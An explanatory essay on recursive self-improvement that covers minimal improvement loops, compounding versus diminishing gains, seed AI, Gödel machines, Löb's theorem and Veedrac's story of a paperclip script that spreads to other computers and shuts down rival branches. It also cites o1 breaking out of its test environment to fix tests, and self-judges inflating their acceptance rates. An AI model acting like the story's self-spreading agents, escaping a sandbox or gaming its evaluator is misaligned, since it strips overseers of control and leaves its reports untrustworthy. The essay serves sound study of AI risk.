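# Recursive Self-Improvement: Can a Simple Program Turn Itself into a Dangerous AI Agent?

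## What a self-improvement loop is

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself in ways that make it both more capable and better at finding further improvements. Suppose someone writes a fairly simple program, gives it a goal and a way to measure its performance, and lets it rewrite its own code whenever the new version scores higher. The simplest version of the worry is that this program, left to run, could turn into a capable and dangerous AI agent.

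The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the later definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who used "recursive self-improvement" to mean self-improvement that raises a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on some task. When Yampolskiy wrote *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he knew of no working example. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) has since collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement.

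### The smallest loop

A self-improvement loop fits in a few lines. The program copies itself, changes the copy, scores it, and keeps whichever version is better.

```
current = seed
repeat:
    candidate = change(copy(current))
    if score(candidate) > score(current):
        current = candidate
```

One pass through the last three lines is a cycle. The *seed* is the program before the first cycle, including anything it can use. The *improver*, here the function `change`, proposes changes. The *evaluator*, here `score`, decides which of two versions is better. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, a numerical score or a person.

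Nothing in these lines requires intelligence. If `change` replaces a random character, nearly every candidate will crash and the loop will discard it. The result also depends heavily on `score`, which alone defines what counts as "better" in the loop. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy, measured separately, did not change. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed its task.

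In the systems that researchers build today, `change` usually calls a *language model*, a neural network trained on text that can write prose and code. The model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training sets. A fairly small model may have 35 billion of them. A model with frozen weights no longer learns, however many cycles the loop runs. The *scaffold* (many papers call it the harness) is the ordinary code around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the control loop that determines when to call the model again. An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by observing, acting and adjusting. Chen, Wang and Qu count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it only once.

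Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a real loop almost as small as the one above. Their seed improver takes a program, asks a language model for several improved versions, and returns the one that scores highest. They then gave the improver its own source code as the program to improve. In their notation each new improver is

I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub>(û, I<sub>t−1</sub>, L)

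where L is the language model and û is the evaluator. To score an improver, û lets it work on a set of sample tasks and averages the scores of the solutions that come out. An improver therefore does well by making other programs better. Zelikman and colleagues declined to call this full recursive self-improvement, because L stays the same throughout: the loop rewrites the scaffold and never touches the weights.

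### Answers, programs and improvers

Discussions of self-improvement often fail to distinguish between three things that can improve. When a coding agent corrects a function that failed a test, its answer improves, but the agent itself is unchanged when it starts its next task. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) distinguishes kinds of improvement by what the update changes, regardless of whether the criticism came from the model itself or an outside tool.

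Now suppose the agent often declares a job finished without running the check that would have exposed its mistake. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a worked example. Its loop reads the failed attempts, finds their common cause, and adds two entries to the agent's memory and a new skill to its scaffold. These changes improve the program that produces the answers, so every later task benefits.

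The procedure that read the failures and chose the remedy is still the same as before, though. To improve that, the loop would have to change how it diagnoses failures, or which changes it tries first. Only then is it recursive. In the pseudocode the difference comes down to one line:

```
    candidate = current.change(copy(current))
```

The improver is now part of the program that the loop edits, so a successful edit to `change` will shape every later cycle. The one test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Adding more of the same resource doesn't count. In Yampolskiy's example, a system that buys more memory runs better but doesn't get better at improving itself, whereas one that designs a faster kind of memory might qualify.

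An improver that can edit itself does not necessarily become better at improving programs. Its edits may make it worse or have no effect, while the program it works on keeps getting better for other reasons. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a swap test that would settle whether the improver itself has improved. The test gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting program and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce. Many studies report improved programs, but rather few have demonstrated an improvement in the improver. Of 26 studies that claimed one, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 kept both the starting program and the budget the same.

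*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Each system must help to produce its successor, and the successor must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. This must continue along a whole line of successors. A system does not meet the standard if it reaches a fixed target more easily only because it starts closer to that target.

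People also mean different things by the "self". A forum post titled *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones and build a better successor, from a "hard" kind, in which a system changes its own architecture and keeps its memories and goals. One commenter objects that these are points on a continuum, since a coding agent that writes much of its own next version already falls between them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also takes a broad view, in which the process may involve a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, with no single program rewriting its own code. Either usage works as long as the writer states which system is supposed to be improving and keeps its boundaries the same throughout the argument.

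### Twenty cycles

How far a loop gets depends on how its gains change from one cycle to the next. Suppose a loop runs for 20 cycles, and the first adds 5 points on an open-ended scale of ability. In the first row of the table, each gain is 0.7 times the one before. In the second, the gains stay constant, and in the third, each is 10% larger than the last.

| Gains per cycle | Total after 5 | Total after 10 | Total after 20 | Gain in cycle 20 |
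|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink to 0.7 of the last | 13.9 | 16.2 | 16.7 | 0.006 |
| Stay constant | 25 | 50 | 100 | 5 |
| Grow by a tenth | 30.5 | 79.7 | 286.4 | 30.6 |

If the first gain is g and each gain is r times the last, the total after n cycles is g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), for any r other than 1. When r is below 1, the loop is *levelling off*, and the total can never pass g/(1 − r), which is about 16.7 points here. When r is above 1 because earlier gains help to produce later ones, the loop is *compounding*, and the total has no upper limit. In these terms, an intelligence explosion is compounding self-improvement that carries a system far past human ability.

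The dispute is over which pattern real loops follow. Yampolskiy gives a hypothetical example of the first pattern. A compiler that speeds up other programs works on its own code and becomes perhaps 20% more efficient, then 3% more on the second pass, and after a few more passes gains nothing. It runs faster but has no new optimizations to apply. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish bounded improvement, which is measured by a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended improvement, in which the system also rewrites the standard for what counts as improvement.

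Recursion does not guarantee compounding gains, as an experiment by Tan and colleagues illustrates. Their system has three levels. The lowest changes the agent's training data, scaffold or weights, the middle one (the improver) decides which changes to make and in what order, and the top one revises the improver after each round. They ran the system for five rounds, with and without the top level. In the second round, from the same starting system and on the same budget, the revised improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. After five rounds, the total gains were 26.2 points with the top level and 20.7 without it. The improver had become better, but gains still shrank from round to round both with and without the top level. By the fifth round, even the revised improver added no more than 1.5 points.

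Some definitions exclude this possibility. Yampolskiy describes a truly recursive system as one that, in theory, escapes diminishing returns. This makes compounding true by definition and leaves no term for what Tan's group measured. It seems better to treat a better improver and growing gains as separate findings, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng do. They ask that any claim of compounding be supported by repeated swap tests in which the newer improver's advantage grows, after accounting for all the resources used.

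A few cycles will rarely show whether a loop is compounding. After five, the constant and the growing loop in the table stand at 25 and 30.5, a gap that could easily be noise in a real experiment. A percentage score also stops at 100, so a compounding loop and a stalled one can both end in a flat line. Sunehag points out that later systems can cut the number of steps needed for an improvement of a given size only so many times before they reach a single step. A loop that compounds for long therefore has to find larger improvements as well as ones that take fewer steps.

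### What "simple" means

The opening question spoke of a fairly simple program, and the word has two senses that pull far apart.

A program can be simple because its text is short. In July 2025 the team behind SWE-bench, a set of programming tests built from real bug reports, announced that an agent with a 100-line Python scaffold had solved 65% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, does little more than pass commands between a language model and a computer. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists results up to September 1, 2026, for more than eighty models in this scaffold. The weakest, Command A, solved 7.8% of the problems, while Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0%. The top scores are now so close to the maximum that Vals AI has retired the test. Changing the scaffold matters much less than changing the model. GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4%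 in Codex, OpenAI's far more elaborate coding agent.

The ability comes from the model, and the hundred lines of code let it act. Self-improvement also depends on the model. Zelikman and colleagues ran their short seed improver with three different models. Average results rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

The definition of the seed includes anything the program can call on. A hundred-line script that calls a large model is short, but the seed as a whole is not simple, because it includes the model's billions of weights, which took an enormous amount of computation and human writing to produce. Someone who counts only the script will conclude that a tiny program has become a capable programmer, when most of the capability was there before the first cycle.

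A seed that is simple in the stronger sense has a short text and relies on nothing else. Such programs exist, and in principle they can produce astonishing things, but they may need a huge amount of computation to do it. Sunehag illustrates this with a program that looks for one particular string of bits by trying every possibility in order. The program is the same few lines whatever the length of the string, but for 40 bits it needs up to about 1.1 trillion tries. If it is given the first 30 bits, it needs at most 1,024. Information already in the seed can replace a vast amount of search, which a seed that contains very little has to do itself.

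### From a loop to a danger

The worry that a self-improvement loop could lead to catastrophe depends on five claims, each building on the ones before, so a working loop would not be enough by itself.

1. The loop starts: the seed can find at least some changes that make it better.
2. It compounds: the gains help to produce further gains, and these do not shrink away.
3. The result is general: the new ability extends to tasks the evaluator never scored.
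4. It acts as an agent, pursuing goals over many steps in the world.
5. It is dangerous: what it pursues does serious harm, and people fail to stop it.

Any of these claims can hold while the next one fails. The compiler that speeds itself up satisfies the first claim but not the second. A loop could compound for a long time on one kind of puzzle and produce only a very good solver of that puzzle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability, and there is some reason to take this gap seriously. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Those gains don't show how the system would do where no such key exists. On the last claim, Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in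 self-improving AI* that reaching recursive self-improvement would not be dangerous in itself, and that safety researchers fear its combination with rogue agents and a loss of human control.

A forecaster who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole chain about a one in three chance. The 80% figure is invented, but it shows how moderate doubts add up. If the seed already contains a capable general model in an agent's scaffold, though, the first, third and fourth claims may be largely true before the loop begins. The argument then depends on how much more the loop must improve the seed.

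People who think a small seed is enough must defend every step in the chain, while those who think a short loop around a capable model is enough start from a much later step. Others reject the claim about short loops because they think such loops level off. If they are right, the danger depends mostly on how capable the seed was to begin with.

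## The case that a small program could grow into a superintelligence

The idea that a small program could become a superintelligence usually starts from Good's argument of 1965, although that argument supports a narrower claim. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

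1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine can design better machines than people can.
3. People designed the machine itself, so it can design one better than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

The "and so on" in this argument requires an extra assumption. A machine that is better at design than its makers can improve on their work once, but the premises don't establish how large the next improvement will be, and the gains could shrink toward zero. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version of the argument Yampolskiy summarizes, therefore adds a "proportionality thesis", the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. If each generation is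 then 10% more capable than the last, the 25th successor is about 11 times as capable as the original. Whether the thesis is true is an empirical question that the argument can't settle.

Good's argument also starts with a machine that already surpasses every human designer. It gives no reason to think that a program worse at design than its own programmers could improve on what they wrote. Good thought people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both to build the first ultraintelligent machine. John von Neumann, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, proposed a critical size for machines that build other machines. Below that size each generation is simpler than the last, while above it the process can become explosive. If so, a program that starts below the threshold cannot improve itself into a superintelligence, and the question is where the threshold lies.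 Some critics put it above human ability, which would mean that a program could not reach it through self-improvement.

### A seed that understands itself

Yudkowsky's "seed AI" was meant to start from a lower level of intelligence. In a 1999 mailing-list message, he described a program that understands its own source code and redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again. It continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent the technology to build better hardware quickly. *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes a starting program with only "minimal intelligence" that would improve itself to human level or beyond.

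Yudkowsky's fullest account calls for a much more complex starting point. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), a chapter published in 2007, describes a mind as a system of interdependent parts on five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. An early AI might have crude versions of all five, but it would still be complex. Yudkowsky considered the search for a single essence of intelligence central to AI's past failures. The chapter explicitly denies that seed AI is a way around the problem of general intelligence by "bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". *Milestones for GISAI*, a message Yudkowsky wrote in August 2001, describes the first stages of the work. (GISAI stood for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", a long design document of that year.) The parts would first have to work in isolation, and then together produce one "choreographed"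 thought, with all the machinery for it set up by hand. In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, and self-improvement only 10%.

The strongest version of the small-seed view involves a compact program with the right parts and a working grasp of its own code, rather than a hundred lines that mutate at random. It holds that such a program, though well below human level, could take over its own development. Yudkowsky's chapter gives several reasons to believe this.

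Evolution, a blind process, produced general intelligence, and the instructions for a human being fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. A language model with 35 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 70,000 megabytes. The comparison is a little unfair, since the genome only builds a brain, which then needs years of experience to reach adult intelligence. Still, it suggests that the starting instructions for a general learner need not be enormous. It is much weaker evidence that they are easy to find, because evolution took a very long time.

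A program that understood its own design might find improvements faster. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps at once, and so does the bare self-improvement loop. Both can therefore almost never find two changes that do harm separately but good together, whereas human engineers routinely plan such changes. Such a program might also be unusually good at programming. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip performs billions of sequential steps in that time. People also have no sense organ for code, and Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI with a built-in sense for the structure of programs might out-program people while remaining worse than they are at nearly everything else. This extends Good's argument, because a machine would have to beat people only at programming, not at every intellectual activity, to improve its own design.

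Human knowledge grows quickly because old knowledge helps people find new knowledge, but Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement because the brains doing the work have stayed much the same. Strong self-improvement is recursive, meaning that each improvement may reveal further ones. How far it goes depends on how many further improvements each one leads to. If the average is 0.9, a single initial improvement produces 10 in all, including itself, and at 0.99 it produces 100. Above 1, the process need not end. An undated Alignment Forum entry on recursive self-improvement quotes Yudkowsky as concluding that the process "should either flatline or blow up", because only a very exact law of diminishing returns would give steady growth in between. That holds if the ratio stays constant, but if it falls as the easy improvements run out, a process that starts above 1 can still die out. The economist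 Robin Hanson expected slow accumulation without any sharp break.

Yudkowsky described self-improvement as beginning in stages. At the lowest stage, the program does only what an optimizing compiler does: it applies fixed routines until they yield nothing more. At the next, more computing power brings further improvement, but the gains grow only linearly as the computing power grows exponentially. Later the program can see many small improvements, but only its programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds. In the stage after that, its own changes sometimes reveal new kinds of improvement. Yudkowsky wrote that without significant intelligence to begin with, a supposed AI would stay at the compiler stage forever. The chapter allows that an unthinking core might be enough in theory, since evolution succeeded without thought, but it gives no design for one.

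A small, clean seed program still looked like a sensible bet because of the state of the field at the time. Soares and Bensinger write in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) didn't work in 2003, and nothing else worked very well either. It was reasonable to guess that progress would require an understanding of intelligence. Anyone who had that understanding could put it into a small program and leave the rest of the work to the program. Such a program could also read its own design. A neural network is much less suited to this, because its abilities sit in weights that nobody wrote and that come with no explanation. The Alignment Forum entry lists neural networks among the architectures that would have a harder time improving themselves.

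### The Gödel machine

Seed AI remained a rough idea, but *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) exactly specifies a program that can rewrite any part of itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The initial program has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and need not be any good. The other is a proof searcher. Built into the program is a list of axioms, the statements from which all proofs must start. They describe

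- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware,
- what each action costs and which inputs count as reward,
- what the designers assume about the environment, including its probabilities,
- the rules of arithmetic and probability,
- the initial program itself, and
- the utility function, which states the goal.

A program can contain its own full description without circularity, just as some programs print their own source code. A typical utility function is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

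u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher does not go through all proofs in order of length. It runs short programs that write proofs, because a short program can sometimes produce a very long proof. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so an invalid proof cannot arise. They also write a candidate piece of code, called *switchprog*. The searcher is looking for a proof of one particular kind of statement:

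u(run switchprog at time t) > u(carry on as before at time t)

If the machine finds such a proof with time left before t, it runs switchprog, which may replace the problem solver, the axioms or the proof searcher. Switchprog may even replace the utility function, but only if the replacement scores higher under the old one. The machine doesn't have to calculate either side of the inequality. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine in the searcher, for instance, it only has to show that the time saved over a long lifetime exceeds the time the change takes.

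Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is "globally optimal". The right-hand side of the inequality includes everything the unchanged machine might do later, including finding and running a better switchprog. So a proof that switching now is better than carrying on also proves that switching now is better than waiting. The proof must also take account of all the later rewrites that this one makes possible, so the machine doesn't need a separate program to improve its improver. But the switch is optimal only relative to the chosen utility function, the axioms (which must be consistent) and the original searcher. The new program may not be the best one possible, and the machine may never find a switch at all.

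### Why proof is too much to ask

No one has built a Gödel machine in the more than twenty years since it was proposed, partly because its search for proofs would take so long. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program w a share of the time equal to its prior probability P(w), which falls steeply with the program's length. If w needs f steps to produce its proof, the whole search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps. Suppose the language has 10 instructions and w is 20 instructions long. P(w) is then 10<sup>−20</sup>, and the search takes about a hundred billion billion times as long as running w. Theorists call this factor a constant because it does not grow with the difficulty of the proof. A Gödel machine may eventually prove that some faster searcher is better, but it has to find that proof with the slow one. Yampolskiy judges this family of methods optimal in theory but not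 feasible in practice. Schmidhuber closes by asking which theorems to include at the start so that the searcher need not prove them from scratch, which would again replace search with knowledge in the seed.

A much better theorem prover would reduce the computation needed, but the larger difficulty is that useful changes can rarely be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that is useful but cannot be proved so. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. This is unconvincing, because engineers regularly adopt changes that worked in tests, without proof that they will keep working. Whether a new way of learning is any good usually depends on what the world is like, and the machine's only information about the world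 is in its axioms. These can include probabilities, so a proof need only concern expected reward. But somebody must specify the probabilities, and the machine must then derive how much reward an altered version of itself would receive under them for the rest of its life. Most later self-improvement loops, including the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, test their changes instead of proving them useful.

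*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) offers another solution, which still requires a proof but of a weaker claim. A language model, a person or a search procedure proposes a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker accepts the change only if the proof is valid. In one demonstration, programs can change the rules of their own language as long as whatever worked before still gives the same result. The checker accepts a new rule that makes the expression (2 3 4) multiply its numbers and give 24, but rejects a change that would double every numerical result. Amin presents this as a remedy for older self-modifying systems such as EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s whose rules produced new rules with no guarantee that they were sound. Such a proof is much easier to find than the kind Schmidhuber requires, but it shows only that a change preserves some stated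 property, not that it is an improvement.

### Trusting a successor

Proof-based self-improvement has another problem, which even unlimited computing power would not solve. Suppose an agent acts only on proofs in a formal system T and is considering building a successor that will do the same. The agent cannot check each of the successor's decisions in advance, because a cleverer successor will think of things the agent has not. The agent therefore needs a general assurance that whatever T proves about the safety of an action is true.

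A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system cannot prove "if this system proves the statement, the statement is true" unless it can already prove the statement.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider an agent much like a Gödel machine. It takes a default action unless it can prove, in a formal system T, that an alternative is at least as good. A successor that follows the same rule seems obviously safe, since it will take either the default or something provably no worse. But to conclude that an action is no worse because T proves it, the agent must prove in T that T's proofs of such claims are correct. By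 Löb's theorem, it can do so only if T already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst action available. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, therefore cannot use this argument to justify even an obviously harmless rewrite.

Adding self-trust to T as an axiom would make T inconsistent. Applied to the statement 0 = 1, the axiom implies that T is consistent, and by another of Gödel's theorems, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that a terrible action is safe. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some time. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed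 later. Either way the goal is met, so it may wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them presses the button. With ZFC and no self-trust, the agent presses the button at once. A good solution has to allow harmless rewrites without allowing endless delay.

The solutions so far are partial. An agent can start with a stack of increasingly strong formal systems, each able to prove that the one below it is reliable. If it starts at level seven, it can justify seven rewrites and then must stop. Fallenstein and Soares prefer a result that uses an endless sequence of systems, each able to prove the next one reliable, so the number of rewrites has no fixed limit. However, these proofs cover only certain statements, such as a claim that the AI does not destroy the world up to time t, for every t. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*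 (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and offers two replacements that remain consistent.

Others use probability instead of proof, but this does not automatically solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system had the button problem in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximize expected utility by choosing what they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its outward behavior. For a more realistic agent that makes its decisions one at a time, they first have to assume that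 these decisions never work against each other. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

None of this prevents a self-improvement loop from running. Löb's theorem limits systems that require proof that a successor is trustworthy. A loop that keeps whatever scores better requires no such proof, so it avoids the obstacle but loses the guarantee that a proof would provide. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that AI's recent successes had come from a move away from logic toward statistical learning. This is awkward for the small-seed view because the Gödel machine, its most exact model, was special because of that guarantee.

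### A plan or an argument

By 2022, critics were asking why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had spent so long on recursive self-improvement when AI seemed to be developing in another way. Soares, also of MIRI, and Bensinger replied that the critics had missed the context. They wrote that around 2008 many people believed AI could never far exceed human ability, or that it would barely change the pace of economic growth. They described recursive self-improvement as a simple argument against both beliefs. In their view, the important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would soon far surpass humans, and this did not depend on anyone building a seed AI.

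A reviewer of the post objected that this leaves out an important point, that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, actually intended to build a seed AI. The reviewer cites the institute's website from around 2006 and a 2011 debate with Hanson in which Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, last revised in April 2001, also supports the reviewer's account. It set out to describe how to get from the technology of the day to an intelligence greater than human, and it assumed this would be done with a seed AI.

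The reviewer is right about the history, but the two accounts overlap more than the exchange suggests. Even the post describes seed AI as Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off, and an organization can use an argument in debate and also plan to act on it. The difference still matters for forecasting, because the plan required a small program that people could design and understand, which nobody produced, while the claim that AI would not stop at human level did not depend on such a program.

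### After deep learning

Soares and Bensinger concede that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. In January 2015, Soares put the chance that it would go "all the way" to general intelligence at between 10% and 40%. They think Yudkowsky was surprised twice, first by how little people came to understand intelligence, and then by how much of it fairly crude methods produced with a lot of computing power. They deny that this damages the argument for recursive self-improvement, and cite AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, as evidence that machines can quickly surpass what human culture has achieved. AlphaZero supports that conclusion, at least for board games, but it is poor evidence for a seed AI because it improved by adjusting its weights and never redesigned its learning procedure.

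The success of large networks also weakens the small-seed view. Yudkowsky had argued that a mind needs a great deal of internal complexity, and that its designers would have to supply most of it. Trained networks do have a great deal of complexity, but it comes from a fairly uniform training procedure that uses huge amounts of data and computation, and the designers never had to understand the parts. As a result, the most capable systems are large, and although a model can read and rewrite its scaffold or the program that trains its successor, it can't read its weights or edit them line by line as a programmer would with code.

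Deep learning also changed the expected order of events. A seed AI was supposed to become powerful by improving itself. Soares and Bensinger now think people might stumble into building an AI that can do enormous damage before it has improved itself much. They still see a decent chance that self-improvement will play an important early part, with general reasoners working to improve their own architecture. Those reasoners would have gained from training the intelligent core that Yudkowsky thought a seed needed.

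## The case that a short loop around a capable model is enough

A trained model already has much of the general ability that a seed AI was supposed to reach, but it does nothing until somebody sends it a question. Some people think this shouldn't reassure us, because a few lines of ordinary code can turn the model into an agent. They argue that the program can be trivial if the model it calls is capable enough. The forum writer Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, makes this case with a story about paperclips.

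### A script for getting paperclips

The model in the story is about as far from an agent as a powerful model could be. It predicts text with better intuition than any human has ever had, but it has no goals, and a single call gives it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. It has no information about the date or who it works for. It also has no memory between calls, so it can't accumulate ideas too advanced for people to check.

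A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way. This time the answer is a short script, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
note = "Goal: maximum paperclips, deadline tomorrow. Programs may call the model."
for idea in model(note + "What could we try?"):
    run(model(note + "Write a program that does this: " + idea))
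```

The script gets a list of ideas from the model, gets a program for each idea, and runs every program. Each call includes the goal and instructions for calling the model again, so the programs can make their own calls. Veedrac stresses that the model can write this script without any hidden motive, just by recognizing that models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas is a good way to get paperclips.

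The user in the story reads the script and declines to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might crash, or it might order a lot of paperclips and stop. But during one of the calls, the model might also infer that it is part of a badly coordinated system with a goal and a deadline. The story escalates from there, and nearly every step needs something the script doesn't provide.

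| What happens | What it takes |
|---|---|
| The user runs the script. | Permission to run unchecked code, and a working command for calling the model |
| The model turns each idea into a program. | Code reliable enough to run without a person to fix it |
| One call proposes telling later calls how much time is left. It can't edit the running script, so it writes a new version with this feature. | A model that can see the fault from inside a single call |
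| The new version asks for improvements to itself, and programs spread to other computers. | Access to those computers, and nobody who limits it |
| A program that fails no longer brings down the rest. | Some way to detect failures |
| One branch starts to save its results in a database. | A shared record that later calls actually read |
| That branch shuts down the others and keeps copies of their programs. | Some way to tell which branch is doing better |

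By the end, a large system of programs is pursuing paperclips and revising itself. The scaffold has improved, but the model at the center of the system is no smarter than before.

As printed, the script would not get past the first row. Veedrac points out that the model made up the command for calling itself, because it has no access to the real one. The script also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the model would receive a request to write code for an empty suggestion. A programmer could fix both faults in a minute, but a person or a program would first have to notice them.

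The script's lack of an evaluator is more serious. It tries each idea once and never counts the paperclips. In the story, later calls make up for this by summarizing and criticizing what earlier calls did, which works only if the model judges its own programs well. STOP, the improver that Zelikman and colleagues built a year later, had an evaluator from the start.

Detecting failures can make a long plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time, so the whole plan succeeds about 12% of the time. If the system detects 90% of failures and retries those steps until they work or a failure goes undetected, the plan succeeds about 80% of the time. Running many copies also helps, and Veedrac notes that only one branch has to survive. With 20 independent attempts at the unchecked plan, the chance that at least one succeeds is about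 93%. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the system would still have to find out which one had worked.

### The loop is the agent

Veedrac argues that the agent in the story is the model together with the code that keeps calling it, and that this code can be "a bunch of janky generated scripts". The model itself never becomes an agent. Even the original script was a crude agent, since it had a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it.

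The agent appears because developers train the model to give good answers. For a question as open as how to get a lot of paperclips, a system that tries things and adjusts is a very good answer. Optimizing hard for good answers therefore makes the model likely to propose building an agent, even if neither the model nor its developers intended that. Forbidding one route doesn't help much. When the user tells the model not to call itself, it next suggests using another model instead.

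*Tools want to become agents*, an earlier forum post, applies the same reasoning to plans. Suppose someone asks an AI for the best plan that uses only resources they control. The AI is one of those resources and is unusually good at what it does, so the best plan will probably use it.

The loop is the agent almost by definition, because a single call to a model can't observe the results of anything. The claim that optimization leads to agents is empirical, and whether it holds depends on the question posed. In the discussion under Veedrac's post, one reader gave the example of measuring a piece of wood with extreme precision, where the answer is only a harmless number. Veedrac agreed that this case is safe because the range of possible answers is so narrow, and defended the claim only for broad domains.

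Another commenter thought the post had started from an intuition and presented it as an argument. This commenter attributed to Veedrac the idea that agency and optimization power are independent, and called it "clearly false for any reasonable definitions". The objection has some force, because a system has optimization power if it can steer events toward a target in many different circumstances, and that usually takes observation and correction, which are a large part of agency. A model that can do neither is less powerful than it appears in the story, and the loop must supply some of the power.

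Veedrac held in the discussion that agency is mainly a way of using power. A dog is an agent, but nobody considers it dangerous for that reason. The two views are compatible if the thesis is stated more modestly. A model needs some kind of loop to run a program and read the error message, so the loop adds ability, though most of the system's ability still comes from the model.

If power and agency go together, training for one may also produce the other. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training models to be effective also makes them more driven and more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. To the extent that this argument is right, "the loop, not the model" becomes less accurate as models improve.

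### Why people would run the script

Someone could accept all this and decline to run the script, as Veedrac's user did. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people in general won't hold back. A tool AI calculates which action would score best and shows the result to a person, while an agent AI makes the same calculation and acts on it. Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011, used the example of Google Maps, which ranks the possible routes and leaves the choice to the driver.

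Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law. If human approval takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up every other step can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can therefore become at most twice as fast. The faster the AI gets, the greater the disadvantage of keeping the person in the process. People also become worse at checking. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, the humans at first added a great deal by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, the humans' mistakes decided more and more games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

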